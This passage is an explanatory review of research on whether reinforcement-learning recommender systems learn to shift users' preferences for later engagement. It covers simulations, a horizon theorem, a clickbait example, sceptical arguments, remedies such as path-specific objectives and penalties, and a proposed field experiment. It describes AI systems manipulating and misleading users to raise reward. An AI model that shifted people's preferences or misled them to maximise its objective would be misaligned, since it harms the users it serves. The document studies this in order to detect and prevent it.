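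*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment, comes closer. It followed the effects of a temporary campaign that a platform ran as part of a content-moderation effort with a social aim. The recommender learned from what users did during the campaign and changed the mix of categories in their feeds, and users remained more engaged after the campaign ended. This mechanism doesn't require a long horizon, but lasting engagement doesn't prove that anyone's tastes changed. The paper suggests that such campaigns can uncover preferences users already had, and a recommender with better information about those preferences will engage users more.

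If we know a system's objective and how users respond, we can mostly work out whether the objective rewards changing users. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* says that an objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy leads to different preferences or beliefs than doing nothing would. This definition includes changes that are side effects. A narrower definition, based on causal influence diagrams, requires the change to be a means to reward. In these diagrams, arrows run from the system's action to the user's later state, and from that state to later rewards. The system can therefore increase a sum of rewards over time by changing the user's later state, but it can't increase the immediate reward that way. Critics who speak of manipulation usually mean the narrower sense.

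Researchers must examine a trained system to know whether it learned the strategy. Carroll and colleagues explain in the 2023 paper that a system may not act on an incentive because it has too little data, too little training or too small a model, or because training settles on a policy that is adequate but not optimal.

All three claims can be true of a system that isn't manipulative. A program that picks maths exercises, for example, is supposed to change what students believe. Many definitions of manipulation therefore add that the influence must be covert, harmful or both. Ashton and Franklin (2022) reject the requirement of covertness in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, holding that people can be manipulated even when they know it is happening and how it works.

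### Simulated users who become easier to predict

Carroll and colleagues (2022) test all three claims at once on simulated users. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, measured in degrees, and so is each item's content. The closer an item is to a user's taste, the more it engages them. Users choose among the items offered partly at random, but those with tastes near 270° choose items that suit them much more reliably than those with tastes near 80°, so they generate more engagement. All users start with tastes near 130°.

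Users' tastes follow a model adapted from economics, in which they shift towards the content users expect to see, though users also give weight to their current tastes. A recommender that keeps showing one kind of item can therefore lead users to expect more of it and come to like it.

Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to maximize immediate engagement and another to maximize total engagement over the long term, and a version of each with a penalty for shifting users' tastes. They scored the chosen items by the user's tastes at the time, the tastes the user started with, and the tastes the user would have developed under random recommendations.

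| Recommender | Engagement by current tastes | By original tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

In this simulation, the long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the myopic one. It did so by moving users away from their original tastes and into a narrow range of new ones, until the items they chose had no value by their original standards. The myopic system shifted users' tastes in the same way, though less, so a short horizon didn't prevent the shift.

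The result shows that reinforcement learning can find such a strategy, but not that it usually does. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which the system would act on its incentive, and they restricted it to six kinds of page to make training easier. They also say that nobody has yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

### User tampering

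Evans and Kasirzadeh call it "user tampering" when a recommender learns to change its users so that they yield more reward later. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), they use a causal influence diagram to show how the incentive arises. In their simulation of a simple media recommender, a standard Q-learning algorithm learned a policy that shifted the simulated users' preferences.

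The simulation relies on the idea that seeing opposing political views can make users more polarized, according to *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), a master's thesis that builds on the simulation. A 2018 study found this effect on social media.

An invented example shows why a recommender might exploit this. Suppose moderate users click on 50% of articles from their own side and 10% of articles from the other side, while partisans click on 70% of articles from their own side. Showing a moderate an opposing article costs 0.4 clicks now. If it turns the moderate into a partisan, it gains 0.2 clicks on every later article. The discounted gain is

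0.2·γ + 0.2·γ² + … = 0.2·γ/(1 − γ)

which exceeds 0.4 when γ is above 2/3. A myopic system would never show the opposing article, because the article loses clicks today.

### Rewards that depend on who the user has become

The 2024 paper on changing preferences provides a general framework for such cases, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary decision process consists of states, actions, rules for how the state changes and one reward function. The dynamic version adds a set of cognitive states θ, which cover anything that affects how a person evaluates things, and gives each its own reward function R_θ. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside state s. A recommender that adds up engagement as it occurs maximizes

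U = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … 

over H steps, where H is the horizon. Each term uses the preferences the person has at that step, including any that the system has caused.

The paper's example is Bob, whom the system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Initially, Bob values being left alone at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Once converted, he values being shown the theories at 100. Over two steps, conversion yields −100 + 100 = 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. Over three steps it yields 100, compared with 30, so the optimal system converts him. With an infinite discounted sum, conversion is optimal whenever γ is above 0.55.

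The same numbers also fit the case of Diana, who is tired and lying on the couch. She dislikes an AI trainer's nudges to exercise, but welcomes them once she has started. Most people would judge the two cases differently, although their mathematics is identical. Finding an influence incentive therefore isn't enough to determine whether the influence is bad.

The sum can even reward a change the user doesn't want. In another of the paper's examples, the user values inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in the original state, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 in the influenced state, so they prefer inaction in both. But influencing the user at every step yields 0 at first and then 20 per step, while doing nothing yields 5 per step. Summed engagement can reward influence in the same way if habituated users click more on everything.

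### What a longer horizon does to the incentive

Researchers had disagreed about whether short or long horizons are safer. The 2024 paper reconciles their arguments by separating three effects. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, because some take many steps to carry out. It can make influence worthwhile despite its initial downsides, as with Bob. It can also include later downsides that a shorter horizon would leave out.

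The paper's Theorem 1 concerns the second effect. Suppose a user has two possible cognitive states, starts in θ_A and moves to θ_B only if the system takes a particular influence action, after which there is no way back. The number of states is finite, and nothing happens by chance. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the long-run average reward per step when policy π starts from s and θ. Let s₀ be the initial state, s′ the state right after the influence action, and Π_A the set of policies that never influence the user. The theorem says that if some policy π satisfies

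r̄(π, s′, θ_B) − max r̄(π_A, s₀, θ_A) > ε, with the maximum over all π_A in Π_A

for some positive ε, then there is an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. In words, if the changed user yields more per step in the long run than the unchanged user ever could, a system that looks far enough ahead will always do best by changing the user.

In the proof, reaching the influence state and taking the influence action loses a fixed amount of reward, however large. After that, the influencing policy's advantage in total reward grows by more than ε per step on average, so it eventually makes up the loss. The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes, and a real service may lose the user first. It also covers only what the objective rewards, not which policy training will produce.

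If the benefit of influence fades, a longer horizon can remove the incentive again. In the paper's worked example, leaving the user alone yields 1 per step. Influencing the user yields −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually going below zero. The system has to choose one course at the start and stick to it.

| Horizon in steps | Total without influence | Total with influence |
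|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 4 | 4 | −3 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 11 | 11 | 25 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

With a horizon of one step, the system cannot change the user. With a horizon of two to five steps it can, but doing so doesn't earn more reward than leaving the user unchanged. Influencing the user earns more reward for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but not for horizons of 16 or more. This is consistent with the theorem, because the long-run average reward is lower for the influenced user than for the unchanged user.

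The form of the horizon matters as well as its length. If the system used an infinite discounted sum instead of a cutoff, influencing the user would yield less than leaving the user alone at any discount factor γ. At γ = 0.8, for example, influence yields −2, compared with 5 for leaving the user alone. A discount factor high enough to count the steps where influence gains reward also gives weight to the losses that follow. Engineers who replace a cutoff with a discount factor may therefore add or remove an incentive to influence users without intending to.

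Clickbait shows the opposite pattern from Bob's case. In the paper's version, a misleading item gets more engagement now but leaves the user disillusioned. Suppose a trusting user gives 3 units of engagement to a misleading item and 2 to an honest one, while a disillusioned user gives only 0.5. A myopic system shows the misleading item, because 3 is more than 2. A system that always looks two steps ahead shows the honest item, because misleading yields 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 and honesty yields at least 2 + 2 = 4. But if the horizon ends at a fixed point, such as the end of a session, even a long-horizon system maximizes engagement by misleading on the final step, because the loss of trust only reduces engagement after that point.

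The paper cites Chen's 2019 talk as evidence that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait, and says that YouTube tested the idea successfully. The REINFORCE experiments described earlier measured watch time and videos watched, neither of which isolates clickbait. The paper also warns that a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait might let the system learn how to addict people.

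Manipulation doesn't require a long horizon, since a myopic system can mislead users to get the next click. But patient manipulation, which gives up immediate reward to change the user in a way that increases later reward, needs some process that takes that later reward into account.

### The case for doubt

Sceptics can accept all of this and still doubt that deployed recommenders manipulate users. In the talk abstract *User Manipulation in Recommender Systems*, Carroll (2023) asked whether recommendations are enough to manipulate users and whether real systems act on their incentives. Sparr says that his thesis is not meant to prove that user tampering happens now, or even that it is possible with current methods. None of the live experiments described here shows a deployed recommender learning to shift preferences to increase later reward.

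The first reason for doubt is that each recommendation probably has a small effect. In the moderate-and-partisan example, one article was enough to convert the user. If it converted only one moderate in a hundred, the strategy would be worthwhile only with γ above 0.995. At γ = 0.95, an article would have to convert more than one moderate in ten. Users may also resist recommendations. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to protect their original preferences. In this model, under certain conditions, recommendations eventually stop having a direct effect on these users' opinions.

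Deployed systems also have limited information about their users, since they record clicks and viewing times but not beliefs. RLUR could hardly move a person from one political view to another by adjusting its eight weights, and the generative recommenders that might do so mostly use rewards that cover only one video.

Finally, the measured gains are small, and much of the improvement probably came from better matching recommendations to people's existing preferences. If changing those preferences were an easy way to increase return visits substantially, we might expect a system rewarded for such visits, such as RLUR, to have gained more.

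This last argument is weaker than it looks. An average gain of 0.5% could mean that everyone uses the app slightly more, or that one user in 200 uses it twice as much. The control group in these tests also gets a recommender, so if both versions shift users' tastes equally, the comparison shows no difference. A small gain shows that one version produces little more engagement on average than the other, but it doesn't measure the total effect of either version on its users.

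The lack of published evidence is also hard to interpret. Companies control the systems and the data, and Carroll and colleagues observe in the 2023 paper that a company would probably suffer if it demonstrated manipulation in its own product. Carroll and colleagues do see some evidence of manipulation within a single step. Angry and sensational posts spread widely, as we would expect if rankers had learned to exploit anger and sensationalism, and companies have had to demote these posts by hand. Supply, demand and users' networks could also explain much of the pattern.

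### Later rewards without a planner

The sceptics' best points concern a single learner that plans for one person. Retraining and live experiments can let later rewards shape a system without such a learner. This happened in the hook-video example through retraining on a long-term total, and in Krueger and colleagues' tests through copying the most successful learners. A company running an A/B test can also keep a version because it changed its users, if the test lasts long enough for the change to affect the metric.

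Because both routes described earlier have limits, they are more likely to produce a general pull towards habit or outrage than a campaign to change one person's mind. This pull can still do harm because it reaches everyone.

### Remedies and their costs

Keeping the objective myopic is the simplest remedy. It removes the direct reward for changing users' later behavior, but leaves clickbait and other one-step tricks in place. It also gives up legitimate uses of planning, such as recommending a difficult first lecture. Engineers who retrain on week-long labels may have a system that is less myopic than they think.

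Another approach lets the system plan but prevents it from using certain effects as a means to reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), call the protected part of the world the "delicate state". In their example, a person stands on a short path, and the agent can either take a long path for a small reward or push the person into a river and take the short path. An ordinary optimal agent pushes. With a path-specific objective, designers calculate the reward as if the person stayed on the path whatever the agent did. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path. It can still take the short path when the person is already out of the way.

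For a recommender, engineers would treat users' preferences as the delicate state and calculate later rewards as if the system had not changed those preferences. This removes the system's reason to convert Bob. But the system may still change preferences by accident, and the 2024 paper notes that Farquhar and his co-authors' own simulated recommender shows how this can go wrong.

A second weakness appears in the clickbait example. If engineers calculate every later reward as if the user still trusted the service, they leave out the loss from changing users as well as the gain. A misleading item then always yields 3 and an honest one 2, so even a long-horizon system misleads every time. The 2024 paper reaches the same conclusion about a closely related objective, which judges rewards by the preferences people would have developed without the system.

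The penalty tested by Carroll and colleagues in 2022 keeps current engagement in the objective and adds two other judgements of the same items:

engagement by current tastes + ν₁ · engagement by original tastes + ν₂ · engagement by tastes under random recommendations

With equal weights, this kept simulated users much closer to both baselines, but it lowered the long-horizon system's engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Kuaishou and YouTube value gains of less than 0.1%, so few companies would accept such a loss voluntarily, although a smaller penalty might reduce engagement less.

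The penalty also depends on what counts as a natural change. Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations as a rough substitute for having no recommender, although people don't normally use random feeds. They acknowledge that the method may penalize harmless changes. Ashton and Franklin object to both the penalty and path-specific objectives because some people are glad to have acquired a new taste. They argue that a recommender can distinguish welcome from unwelcome changes only if it learns people's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a show but wish they didn't, and engagement data record only the enjoyment.

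A recommender could therefore ask for consent to a likely change, much as film classifications warn viewers before they watch. Ashton and Franklin admit that this might create an incentive for a system to influence people's meta-preferences instead. The 2023 paper on manipulation suggests that Meta could ask users how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and take the answer into account. But a company that earns money from viewing has a reason to ignore people who want to watch less.

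The strictest rule in the 2024 paper permits a policy only if every version of the user would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. This protects Bob, whose original self rejects conversion, but it also rules out nudging Diana, whose tired self objects. The paper compares eight objectives, including this one, and finds that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful in many settings.

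### An experiment that could decide it

A company could test the three claims together by randomly assigning users to four groups for several months. The first group would get a ranker trained only on immediate responses. The second would get one trained on the discounted total of later responses, with the same data, model size and amount of exploration. For the third, engineers would use the path-specific method as a diagnostic, calculating later rewards as if users' tastes had stayed the same. The fourth would get a feed with little personalization, as a rough substitute for no recommender.

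Before and after the experiment, researchers would ask all four groups about their interests, political views and desired time on the service. At the end, they would show everyone the same varied selection of items for two weeks to isolate the change in users. By the usual rule for sample sizes, detecting a shift of 0.02 standard deviations on a survey scale takes about 40,000 respondents per group. That is feasible for a large platform, although the company would have to keep dropout rates similar across groups.

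If the personalized groups ended up with different tastes from the fourth group, the recommender would have changed its users. Comparing how much changed and unchanged users engage with the same items would then indicate whether the change raised the objective. If the ordinary long-horizon ranker moved people towards more profitable tastes and the version with fixed tastes didn't, the reward for changing tastes would be the likely explanation. If the myopic ranker moved people just as far, a long horizon would not be necessary for the harm.

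The third group's ranker needs a model of how tastes develop, which is the weakest part of the design. Carroll and colleagues trained such a model on simulated choices, then used it to train and evaluate recommenders. Its estimates correctly placed the penalized long-horizon system above the unpenalized one, but they put the unpenalized system's combined score on the three measures of engagement at 7.17, when the true score was 3.36. A company that relied on the model alone would have noticed the problem but underestimated it. Engineers should therefore check the model's forecasts against the choices people make from the shared selection.

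A single experiment would not show the effects of many rounds of retraining. The company would need to retrain each ranker only on its own group's data and keep the groups separate for several rounds. It should also publish the reward, the discount factor and the length of the training histories, so that outsiders can tell which horizon it tested.

Outsiders cannot run this experiment without the company's cooperation or a legal right to its data. They can create automated accounts and record what a feed shows them, but these accounts have no preferences for the feed to change. Measuring a change in people's tastes would not show that the change was unwelcome, so researchers should also use the final survey to ask people whether they are glad their tastes changed.
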